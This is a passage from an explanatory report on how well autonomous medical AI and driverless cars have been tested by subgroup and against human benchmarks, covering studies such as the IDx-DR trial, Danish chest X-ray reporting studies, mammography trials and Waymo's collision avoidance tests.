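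Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically detected 50% of findings in Hispanic or Latino patients, with a 13% false alarm rate, and 70% in White patients, with a 28% false alarm rate. This suggests that a single threshold is too high for one group or too low for another. Training on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group did not remove the gap.

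These results do not prove that the models rank patients equally well in every group. In Boston, the typical AUROC gap by race was 0.060, but a gap usually had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant. AUROC also differed by age in 64 of the models.

Lotfinia and colleagues suggest looking at each group's threshold before retraining a model, though they did not test this. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already listed problems with it. A small group provides too few cases to set a threshold accurately, combining attributes multiplies the number of thresholds, and people do not always describe their race in the same way.

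### Worse than its own average, or worse than a human

Audits often compare groups with one another. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), for example, measures each group's underdiagnosis rate against that of the largest group. Wong and colleagues checked the second Epic sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, but compared it with clinicians only across all patients combined. Such audits can find faults in the software, but they can't show whether a group would be better off with its human fallback.

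Suppose radiologists miss 20% of disease in both men and women, while software misses 5% in men and 15% in women. Replacing the radiologists would introduce a 10-point gap between the sexes, but it would help both. Now suppose the software misses 12% in both, while radiologists miss 20% in men and 10% in women. Replacing the radiologists would close the gap but harm women. An audit done before removing human fallback therefore needs the human miss rate in each group as well as the software's.

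The 90% sensitivity for subtle hip fractures has the same problem. It is low for that model, but radiologists also find subtle fractures hard, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not report how many of these fractures radiologists would have caught.

Yang and colleagues compared their model with three radiologists on 666 films. The model matched or beat the radiologists overall at detecting three conditions, but its miss rates differed more between groups than theirs did. This wider gap is a reason to worry about Black women, for example, but it does not show that they would do worse with the model than with radiologists. To find that out, a hospital would have to compare the model's miss rate for Black women with the radiologists' miss rate for them.

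British breast screening offers a more direct comparison. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's software with the first human reader on mammograms from 115,973 women. They followed the women for 39 months, so cancers that everyone had missed at screening could still be counted. The software caught 54.1% of cancers and the first reader caught 43.7%, but the software raised slightly more false alarms.

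The non-inferiority margin was set in advance at 5 percentage points. A group passed on sensitivity if the data ruled out the software being more than 5 points worse than the reader, and two groups failed.

| Group | Women | Software's sensitivity minus the reader's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived tenth of areas | 2,192 | +7.0 points | −10.3 to +24.4 |
| Mixed ethnicity | 1,132 | −4.8 points | −16.0 to 0.0 |

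The software failed the test for women from the most deprived areas even though it found more of their cancers than the reader did. The result for women of mixed ethnicity could reflect a real shortfall or bad luck. If cancer was as common in these groups as in the whole study, they contained only about 38 and 20 cases. Kelly and colleagues saw no systematic disparities. That fairly describes the study as a whole, but it would be weak grounds for removing readers for either group.

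In British screening, a second reader also checks each mammogram. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced only that reader with the same software and had pairs of human readers settle the disputed cases. The new arrangement found 49.2% of cancers, compared with 48.0% for the old one. But 25 of the 29 groups they examined had fewer than 300 cancers. Among women screened on Siemens machines, sensitivity fell by 5.7 points, a difference of two cancers out of 35.

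### Choosing the groups

Testers often start with race, sex and age because records contain them. They should also include any group for which the software receives a different kind of input or an error does more harm. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* notes that accent matters for dictation software, while lesion type and camera equipment matter for images of the inside of the womb. It cites tests in which five commercial speech recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that miss rates for software that detects retinal disease differed by 43 percentage points between two age groups but only 3 between the sexes.

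Equipment can matter as much as patient characteristics. In the British mammogram study, the software recalled 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened on a newer one. Testers can check for such differences only if the data includes the machine used for each scan, so *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises identifying the relevant groups within the test data.

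The boundaries of a group also affect the result. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* tested a tool meant for adults on children and found a specificity of 74% at ages 2 to 6 and 90.3% at ages 7 to 14. The researchers divided the children at age seven partly to get groups of similar size. Performance might be even worse at age two, but an average over ages 2 to 6 would hide it.

Combining attributes soon leaves too few patients in each group for a reliable comparison. Lotfinia and colleagues had 552 Hispanic or Latino patients in their test data. Dividing them by sex, four age bands and three types of insurance would make 24 groups averaging 23 patients each, and only some of those patients would have the disease. When the researchers compared racial groups within the same hospital, the AUROC gap needed for significance was typically 0.066. It rose to 0.143 when they also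 held X-ray view and age band constant.

Counting images instead of people can also overstate the evidence, because one patient may have many X-rays and errors on them tend to go together. When Lotfinia and colleagues assigned patients to racial groups at random, a test that treated every image as independent still showed a "significant" gap in false alarms 52% of the time, compared with the expected 5% for a test that counted patients.

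Testers can't test every combination, so they have to choose the ones they have a specific reason to worry about. For instance, an X-ray tool designed for adults might do badly on very young children imaged with a portable scanner, because both the anatomy and the image would differ from those it was designed for.

### Lives saved overall and harm to a few

If the system would reduce total harm but increase it for one group, someone must still decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, even after a perfect audit. People have argued about this for years with driverless cars.

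In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves argued against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars when modestly safer ones could already save lives. The report became known for the idea that cars 10% safer than human drivers are good enough to deploy. If human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and cars 10% safer could replace them all, each year of delay would lead to 4,000 avoidable deaths, and waiting ten years for a better car would lead to 40,000.

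In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) agree that automated cars should be at least as safe overall as human drivers, but say this is not enough. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They also cite a less extreme example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Net risk falls in both cases, but some people bear more risk so that others bear less, which is called risk transfer.

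An expert group for the European Commission took a similar position in 2020. According to Koopman and Widen, it recommended that no category of road user should face more risk of harm, even if total harm falls. It also suggested that cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk, so leaving cyclists no worse off might not be enough. Koopman and Widen add that *Automated Vehicles* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, recommends against transferring risk to vulnerable groups.

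Part of the case for such rules is legal. Courts judge a driver by what happened in the crash, and saving 1,000 lives does not earn a person "a coupon for one free homicide", as Koopman and Widen put it. American regulators likewise tend to order recalls over specific dangerous behaviour, whatever the car's overall record. Much of the rest is a prediction that the public will reject cars that harm vulnerable people in a recognisable pattern. Although this prediction does not prove that risk transfer is wrong, it matters even to someone who cares only about total deaths, because a backlash could take the cars off the road and lose the lives they would have saved.

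The main reply is that protecting every group can cause more deaths than it prevents. Koopman and Widen concede that limiting risk transfer may reduce the safety benefit. In Goodall's example, keeping the cars off the road would save 100 pedestrians, but 1,000 occupants would die. Many people are occupants on one day and pedestrians on another, so they might be safer overall, though this doesn't help a child who walks to school and seldom rides in a car. Giving every group a veto also makes the decision depend on how finely someone divides the population, since some narrowly defined group will almost always do worse.

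The harm done by a delay depends on how many cars it holds back and for how long. If the new cars would do only 1% of the country's driving, a 10% improvement would save about 40 of the 40,000 lives lost each year, so taking a month to fix the school bus problem before deploying them would mean three or four more deaths. Holding back a car that could replace half the country's drivers for five years because of a slight rise in risk for one group would be much harder to defend.

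It is also hard to know that a car is 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths with 80% statistical power. Even a real reduction might not come from the automation. Koopman and Widen describe a car that is safer than the average older car because of its automatic emergency brakes, but more dangerous with its computer driving than with a human driving. They cite an analysis of one driver-assistance feature in which the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off, although the cars still compared well with the national average. A company deciding whether to remove the human driver therefore has to compare the same car with and without one.

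### Three rules applied to the same hospital

Several rules fall between accepting any change that reduces total harm and rejecting any change that makes a group worse off. Suppose a hospital network sees 100,000 patients a year with a certain lung disease, in four non-overlapping groups. The figures below are invented. The network knows from long follow-up how many cases it now misses with radiologists involved, and it has tested the software alone on a smaller set of patients. The upper limit is the highest miss rate for the software that is consistent with the test results at 95% confidence.

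| Group | Ill patients a year | Missed now | Software's misses in the test | Upper limit | Expected misses a year with software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 80 | 80,000 | 3,200 (4%) | 100 of 5,000 (2%) | 2.4% | 1,600 |
| Adults of 80 and over | 15,000 | 1,200 (8%) | 120 of 2,000 (6%) | 7.0% | 900 |
| Children | 3,000 | 120 (4%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 8.5% | 210 |
| Adults with past lung surgery | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 12% | 80 |
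| All | 100,000 | 4,640 | | | 2,790 |

Removing the radiologists for everyone would prevent about 1,850 misses a year but add 90 among children. The software misses three times as large a share of cases among the oldest adults as among younger adults, but the oldest adults would still be better off without the radiologists.

Suppose the network requires that no group be made materially worse off, so it will remove the radiologists only if the software is non-inferior in every group, with a margin of 1 percentage point. The software fails this test for children because it is clearly worse for them. It fails for surgery patients because 50 cases are too few to rule out a miss rate of 12%, and the rule allows at most 7%. The network therefore keeps the radiologists for everyone and continues to miss 4,640 cases a year.

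The margin should depend on the human miss rate and on what a miss does to the patient. A margin of 5 points is tolerable when the human reader catches 44% of cancers, as in the mammogram study. Widening the margin to 5 points here would raise the limit for children to 9%, more than double the human miss rate of 4%. The software would then pass for children, although it would probably miss 7% of their cases.

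If the network instead removes radiologists only for groups where the upper limit for the software's miss rate is below the present rate, both large groups of adults qualify, while children and surgery patients keep their radiologists. The expected number of misses is 2,740 a year, 50 fewer than if the software worked alone for everyone. Surgery patients may be slightly worse off while they wait, since the software could be better for them too. If it misses 4% of their cases, the network would need a little over 1,000 test cases, about six months' worth of these patients, for a 90% chance of showing that it beats the radiologists.

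This rule creates practical problems. The network must identify the protected groups before the software reads their films, which is easy for children but harder for surgery patients if their records are incomplete. It must also keep enough radiologists to read the remaining films well. If a protected group were defined by race, staff would have to sort patients by race, which raises the same problems of self-description as using separate thresholds.

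**Extra weight for vulnerable groups.** The network could also count each missed case in a child as several missed cases in adults. Removing the radiologists for everyone would prevent 1,940 misses among adults and cause 90 among children, so the weighted total would favour removal unless a child's case counted for more than about 21 adult cases. If the oldest adults received the same extra weight as children, no weight would prevent removal, because the software would detect 300 more cases among the oldest adults and 90 fewer among children. The result therefore depends heavily on whom the network considers vulnerable. The rule also does not account for uncertainty in the estimate for surgery patients. If the software missed 12% of their cases, it would miss 240 a year, twice as many as are missed now.

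Weights matter only when one decision has to cover several groups. If the network can decide separately for each group, counting each child ten times does not change whether the software or the radiologists miss more children. On the road, one decision often has to cover several groups. A robotaxi company can keep its driverless cars away from schools while buses are loading, but cyclists use many of the same streets as everyone else, and the company can't put a safety driver back in the car every time one appears. The regulator then has to decide how much extra risk to cyclists, if any, it would accept in return for fewer deaths overall, and it should state that limit before it sees the results.

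## Trials of diagnostic systems that act without a clinician

A limit on missed cases protects patients only if someone tests the system against it. IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage that can cause blindness), was tested against such a limit in a trial before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2018. It was the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician interpreting the images.

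### The IDx-DR trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which ten American primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Clinic employees with no experience of photographing eyes had four hours of training, then took two pictures of each retina. The software either rejected the pictures as too poor to read or reported whether the patient had more than mild retinopathy, the level at which American guidelines advise doctors to consider treatment.

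Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures without knowing the software's result, and the majority view counted as the correct diagnosis. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end, so the company could not adjust the software to suit these patients.

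In all, 892 people completed the trial.

| Software's result | Had the disease | Did not have it | No complete reference diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 173 | 65 | |
| No disease | 25 | 556 | |
| Images too poor | 10 | 23 | |
| All | 208 | 644 | 40 |

Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%), and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) after a correction the researchers had planned in advance. The software could read the images of 96.1% of the patients who had a reference diagnosis. Most of the cases it missed were less advanced. It caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when the readers also used scans that measure swelling in the retina.

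An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the reference pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's, and partly to the inexperienced camera operators. A clinic relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, but in practice it missed 13%.

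### Fixed thresholds and no clinician

The company had discussed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity with the FDA, and the software exceeded both. But to succeed, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial is good evidence that the software catches at least four in five cases, but the true figure could still be below the 85% target.

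The trial also did not compare the software with a clinician, because no eye doctor examined the same patients in the usual way. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. The software did better than all three, but the patients were different, and a human benchmark ranging from 33% to 73% is hard to use. An ophthalmologist at each clinic could have examined the trial's patients to provide a better one.

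For many of these patients, though, the alternative was no eye examination at all. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as guidelines recommend. Suppose 100 patients have the eye disease, and 50 of them see an eye doctor, who catches 73% of their cases, or about 37. Software that tested all 100 at their ordinary clinic would find about 87, but would help only those who then went to a specialist. If fewer than about 42% of those 87 went, fewer patients would reach treatment than before.

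A patient who already sees an eye doctor every year could lose more by relying on the software instead, because the doctor also looks for other diseases. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the other six had glaucoma. The trial was not designed to test for glaucoma, and its results do not support replacing a full eye examination with the software.

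### Who was in the trial and who dropped out

Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting patients with high blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. Among the 819 people in the main analysis, 32% of those recruited through this enrichment had the disease, compared with 19% of the rest. Without enrichment, the researchers would have needed about 1,020 people to find the same 198 cases.

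Enrichment saves time, but it can make software look more accurate than it is, because patients with very high blood sugar may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. The researchers corrected the specificity for enrichment but not the sensitivity, so the software might catch fewer than 87% of cases in an ordinary clinic.

The trial excluded people with persistent blurred vision, vision loss or floaters, and anyone who had had retinal surgery or laser treatment. The FDA limited its authorisation to adults aged 22 and over who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy, which broadly matches the people tested. Clinics still have to ask about symptoms, because the trial provides no evidence about patients with floaters.

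The reported sensitivity leaves out ten patients with retinopathy whose images the software rejected. Counting them as missed cases lowers sensitivity to 83%. These patients are in less danger than the 25 whom the software wrongly cleared, as long as the clinic sends them to a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40 people who lacked a complete reference diagnosis. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7%, which was still high enough for the trial to succeed.

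The 73 people missing from the main analysis, for either reason, differed from those included. Black participants made up 28% of those analysed but 47% of those left out. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but in a simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 500 trials. People aged 65 and over were also more likely to be left out. Cataracts may explain part of this, since 48% of those left out had lenses that were cloudy or impossible to grade, compared with 10% of the others.

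Among the people analysed, the researchers found no significant effect of age, sex, race or clinic on sensitivity. This is only mildly reassuring because there were only 198 cases. If retinopathy was as common among Black participants as among the others, about 56 Black participants had it, and the trial would probably have missed a 10-point gap in sensitivity between the two groups.

### Later retinal systems

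The maker of IDx-DR has reported that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Wide use shows that clinics find the software practical, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because nobody routinely re-examines the patients the software clears.

Other companies have since tested their own systems. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a study of EyeArt, which detected 95.7% of cases that needed referral in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes in England. The study covered far more people than IDx-DR's maker tested, but they were already attending a national screening programme, so improving access to testing is a weaker reason to use the software there. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients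 in total. As in the IDx-DR trial, expert readers at a reading centre supplied the correct diagnoses. Employees of AEYE-DS's maker wrote much of the paper.

The company behind IDx-DR also ran a new study when it changed the camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a handheld version that takes one picture of each eye instead of two and captures less of the retina. Eight clinics enrolled patients for the study in 2023. The earlier results could not have shown whether the software would work with less of the retina in view.

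The ACCESS trial, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also summarises, measured an outcome closer to patient benefit. Researchers randomly assigned young people with diabetes to an autonomous AI examination or to usual care, and everyone in the AI group completed the examination. This supports the argument about access, but completing an examination does not show that patients will keep their sight.

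### Chest X-rays reported as normal

IDx-DR looks for one disease, whereas a program that reports chest X-rays as normal has to rule out everything a radiologist might find, from a broken rib to a tumour.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, ran a commercial program on old films from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the films abnormal. The program cleared 10 of these as normal, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original reports. It also cleared 120 of the 429 normal films, a specificity of 28%.

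The software would therefore have spared radiologists from reading 130 films, or 8.5% of the total. Although its sensitivity was 99.1%, one in 13 of the films it cleared was abnormal, because most of the patients had something wrong with them. Only one of the ten misses was critical, a faint sign of pneumonia, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

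The reports' 72.3% sensitivity probably understates what the radiologists saw, because they were writing for other doctors and may have left out old or harmless findings. The gap was much smaller for critical abnormalities, where sensitivity was 99.8% for the software and 93.5% for the reports.

In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), the same team tested several thresholds on films from 1,961 Danish patients. This time they counted films with only minor, predefined findings as normal. The table gives approximate numbers of abnormal films cleared, calculated from the sensitivities.

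| Sensitivity | Normal films cleared, of 730 | Abnormal films cleared, of 1,231 | Share of all films cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 | 21% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 15 more normal films for each extra miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only about three more for each extra miss. A hospital that looked only at the average number of films cleared per extra miss could overlook this drop. The researchers set these thresholds using the same films on which they measured the results, so a hospital would have to test its chosen threshold on new patients.

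Nash and colleagues cite specificities of 28% to 67% at sensitivities above 99%. These figures come from different programs and hospitals, and even at the highest specificity, radiologists would still have to read a third of the normal films.

### What counts as normal

Studies also differ in what they count as a normal film. The 2023 Danish study counted a film as normal only if it had no abnormalities. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) counted a film as normal if the patient needed no further imaging or follow-up. A film showing an old, healed rib fracture could therefore be abnormal in the first study and normal in the second.

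Kumar and colleagues, most of whom worked for the software's maker, tested it on 522 films from family doctors' patients and outpatients in England. Under their definition, 88% of the films were normal, compared with 28% in the 2023 Danish study. The software's sensitivity, 96.9%, was lower than in Denmark, but only two of the 348 films it cleared were abnormal, because a far smaller share of the films were abnormal to begin with.

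One of those two patients had lung cancer. One cancer in 348 cleared films is consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 60, a range too wide to show how often the software would clear a film from a patient with cancer. A stricter threshold would have caught both missed cases, but specificity would have fallen from 76% to 52%. A newer version of the software also caught the cancer, but one film is weak evidence that the new version is safer overall.

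*Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* used a third definition, "no actionable disease", on 14,057 outpatient films. The software cleared about a fifth of them, missed significant findings in 0.06% of cases and missed no critical ones. The study counts the absence of disease as the positive result, so its "sensitivity" of 29.1% is what the other studies call specificity. A buyer who compared the headline figures would wrongly think the software missed most disease.

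Nash and colleagues want professional bodies or regulators to agree on a definition before hospitals let software report films on its own. The right definition may depend on the patient. Scarring that a radiologist would ignore in someone with long-standing lung disease could be important in a healthy 25-year-old, and a recent operation leaves marks that would be alarming in anyone else. A program that is given only the image can't tell these patients apart.

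### How serious the misses are

In the 2024 study, the researchers also set the software's sensitivity to 87.2%, the same as the hospitals' reports, so that each missed 158 abnormal films. A radiologist then graded how serious each mistake was without knowing whether it came from the software or a report.

| Severity of the missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
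| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |

When the software and the radiologists had the same number of misses, nearly twice as many of the software's were critical. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports lead researcher Louis Plesner's explanation that radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software does not. In one case, a radiologist spotted a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining and sent the patient for a CT scan. The software missed the tumour when set to 98.0% sensitivity but caught it at 99.0%.

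To make as few critical misses as the radiologists' reports, the software needed a sensitivity of at least 95.4%. At that level it would clear about 57 abnormal films, roughly a third of the 158 that the reports cleared. A trial that only required the software to match the radiologists' overall sensitivity would therefore have let it make more critical misses than the reports did.

The ratio is uncertain because only one radiologist graded the misses and the counts, 27 and 14, are small. But recording severity takes little extra work once researchers have identified the misses, and trials of autonomous systems should set a separate limit for critical misses.

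### An average across eleven studies

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven studies of chest X-ray software. The estimated sensitivity is 97.8% (95% interval 94.8% to 99.1%) and the estimated specificity is 94.8% (53.0% to 99.7%). The share of films that the software cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% and averaged 42.3%.

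Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such software is ready for clinical use, but they rate the certainty of their evidence as low. Five of the eleven studies had a high risk of bias, and only two were prospective, meaning they followed new patients as they came in.

The average of 42.3% is a poor guide to how much work a hospital would save. It is the plain mean of the 12 results in Vasilev and colleagues' table, although they call it weighted, so a set of 810 films counts as much as one of 1.3 million. Weighting by the number of films gives about 77%. The table also lists the 2023 Danish study at 28%, which is the share of normal films cleared, not of all films.

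The highest clearance rate, 99.8%, comes from a study of about a million films in India, of which 0.3% were abnormal. The software missed a third of the abnormal films. A high clearance rate doesn't by itself show that software performs well, because a program that called every film normal would have cleared 100%.

The pooled specificity depends partly on a large study in Moscow by some of the same researchers. They ran the software on 575,549 screening films, and their table shows 260,058 correct alarms and no false ones. That would mean 45% of the people screened had an abnormal film, but the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. More likely, the study checked the alarms less strictly than the cleared films. The 290 misses among roughly 315,000 cleared films are more relevant to removing radiologists, but the accuracy of that count depends on the checks that found them.

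### Mammograms that nobody reads

Breast screening has larger trials than chest imaging, but in most of them at least one radiologist reads every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reviews ways to use the software. It can replace one of two readers, with a human settling disagreements, or support a radiologist who makes the decision. It can also clear low-risk mammograms by itself, and only this use leaves some women with no human reader.

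The Spanish trial AITIC tested triage software on mammograms from 31,301 women in Córdoba. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes how the software labelled low-risk mammograms normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial was paired, so the researchers assessed every woman's mammogram both this way and by ordinary double reading.

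The new arrangement cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, according to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, so it failed its non-inferiority test on recalls.

AITIC made two changes at once. Software cleared low-risk films without a human reader, and it helped radiologists read the rest. The roughly 31 extra cancers must have been found in the films that radiologists read with the software's help, because clearing a film unread cannot find a cancer that a human would have missed. They are therefore not evidence that leaving films unread is safe. Judging that requires the number of cancers among the cleared films, including those that appear only later. A hospital could keep the software's help and still have radiologists read the low-risk films, which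 would find at least as many cancers but save much less work.

MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, used software to send low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and to mark suspicious areas for them (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Reading work fell by 44% (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*). A Swedish study published in 2026 also found fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings, with AI-supported reading (AuntMinnie, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). These results support removing the second reader from most films, as does the British study in which Warren and colleagues replaced that reader with software. They do not show what would happen if a screening programme removed the first reader as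 well.

EDITH, a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening that began in England in November 2026, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Xinhua reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang [张], 2026) that at least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, so this trial will not test screening without a radiologist either. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published from 2015 to 2025, concludes that nobody has yet produced the evidence needed to replace radiologists altogether.

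### Accuracy, readers and outcomes

Most of these trials are accuracy studies, which compare the software's answers with the best available diagnosis. They are fairly quick and can show how often a system would wrongly clear a patient, but not whether flagged patients get treatment or whether cleared patients stop seeing a doctor who would have found something else.

In a multireader study, several clinicians and the software assess the same set of cases. This provides the human benchmark that the IDx-DR trial lacked, but the benchmark may be too low. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which software outperformed radiologists in such studies, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.81 on ordinary mammograms. When researchers compared software with radiologists' decisions in actual screening programmes, the two performed about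 equally well. Radiologists may do worse in an experiment because the mix of cases is unusual and their answers don't affect any patients. A hospital that took its benchmark from the experiment could therefore remove radiologists who were as good as the software in practice.

A randomised trial of outcomes assigns some patients to the system alone and others to the current arrangement, then compares the number of deaths, cases of lost sight or late-stage cancers. It measures the combined effect of every step from test to treatment, including missed appointments and diseases the software does not look for. Such a trial is slow and needs many patients, and the software may have changed by the time the trial ends. If the system replaces a clinician who now sees every patient, the trial would also expose people to the risk it is meant to measure, so researchers need good accuracy results first.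 That objection is much weaker where patients now get no examination, as with many people with diabetes.

### Few authorised devices have such trials

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI medical device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, although their table lists four of those 34 trials as retrospective. Three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The IDx-DR trial would not meet that definition because it measured accuracy.

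Most of the 34 trials were small (25 had 500 participants or fewer). Only nine reported any subgroup analysis, and only three reported results by race or ethnicity. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials.

The census probably misses some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries, some of which they could not open, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They found trials for 3 of 1,059 radiology devices. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* counted any prospective testing mentioned in the FDA's documents up to June 2024 and found it for 33 of 717 devices. That is about 5%, which is still low but more than ten times the rate in the census.

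The census also does not separate devices that act alone from those that advise a clinician. Most companies do not have to run a trial, because the FDA usually accepts evidence that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That may be tolerable for a program that highlights a spot on an X-ray for a radiologist to consider. But if a company later wants the same program to report X-rays by itself, the original authorisation may rest on no evidence about how it performs alone.

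Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that companies test devices on at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, then run outcome trials with at least 2,000. Those numbers would improve on most of the 34 trials, but a single minimum can't suit every disease. At the rate in Córdoba under ordinary double reading, screening 2,000 women would find about 13 cancers, too few to show whether removing the radiologists had caused harm.

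## Rare conditions: constructed tests and incidents on the road

Researchers who need more patients with a disease can recruit people who are likely to have it, as the IDx-DR trial did. A robotaxi company has no similar way to find more cases of a pedestrian falling in front of a car, so if it wants evidence about such events before it removes the safety driver, it has to create them in tests.

### Staging a dangerous situation

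The most direct method is a track test, in which a real car encounters a foam pedestrian or a driver who cuts in on purpose. This tests the actual sensors and brakes, but each run needs a crew, and nobody can safely stage a high-speed crash with people on board.

Engineers can also replay the sensor data recorded on an earlier drive to see what new software would have done. They can alter the recording, for instance by moving another car a few metres, so that a near miss becomes a likely collision. In a fully simulated test, a program generates the road, the traffic and the sensor data. Engineers can also reconstruct a crash involving human drivers and replace one of them with the software.

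Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a United Nations framework that combines simulation with track tests, road tests, audits and monitoring after launch.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Before Waymo began driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it tested how its software responds to emergencies that other people cause. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes these tests, in which each scenario begins with another road user's surprising action, such as running a red light. Waymo uses other tests for broken sensors.

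The engineers first list possible conflicts by combining types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals, then drop combinations that cannot lead to a collision or fall outside the operating domain. They compare the list with records of human crashes, dashcam footage and Waymo's own drives to find gaps. For San Francisco, they began with scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, and looked for differences between the two cities. Crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd into the road. They also added a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

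Next they turn each conflict into scenarios with set speeds, positions and timings. Many of these come from sensor recordings that Waymo makes on a test track. The test drivers keep a safe distance from one another, and engineers can later alter the recording to make a collision more likely. They simulate scenarios that are too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those involving trams.

The engineers then run both the new software and a model of a human driver through every scenario in a simulator. The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), represents a sober driver who is always looking at the danger. Its reaction time is based on data from human drivers and varies with the situation, so it responds faster when a danger becomes obvious suddenly than when it builds up gradually. The engineers simulate NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and use whichever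 result is best, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing which would work best. They also set a stricter reaction time for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

Nobody drives like the NIEON model all the time, because everyone looks away from the road now and then. This makes it a stricter human benchmark than an average crash rate, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. But the comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. The model starts with the Waymo car's speed and position, so the comparison cannot show whether a careful person would have slowed down earlier.

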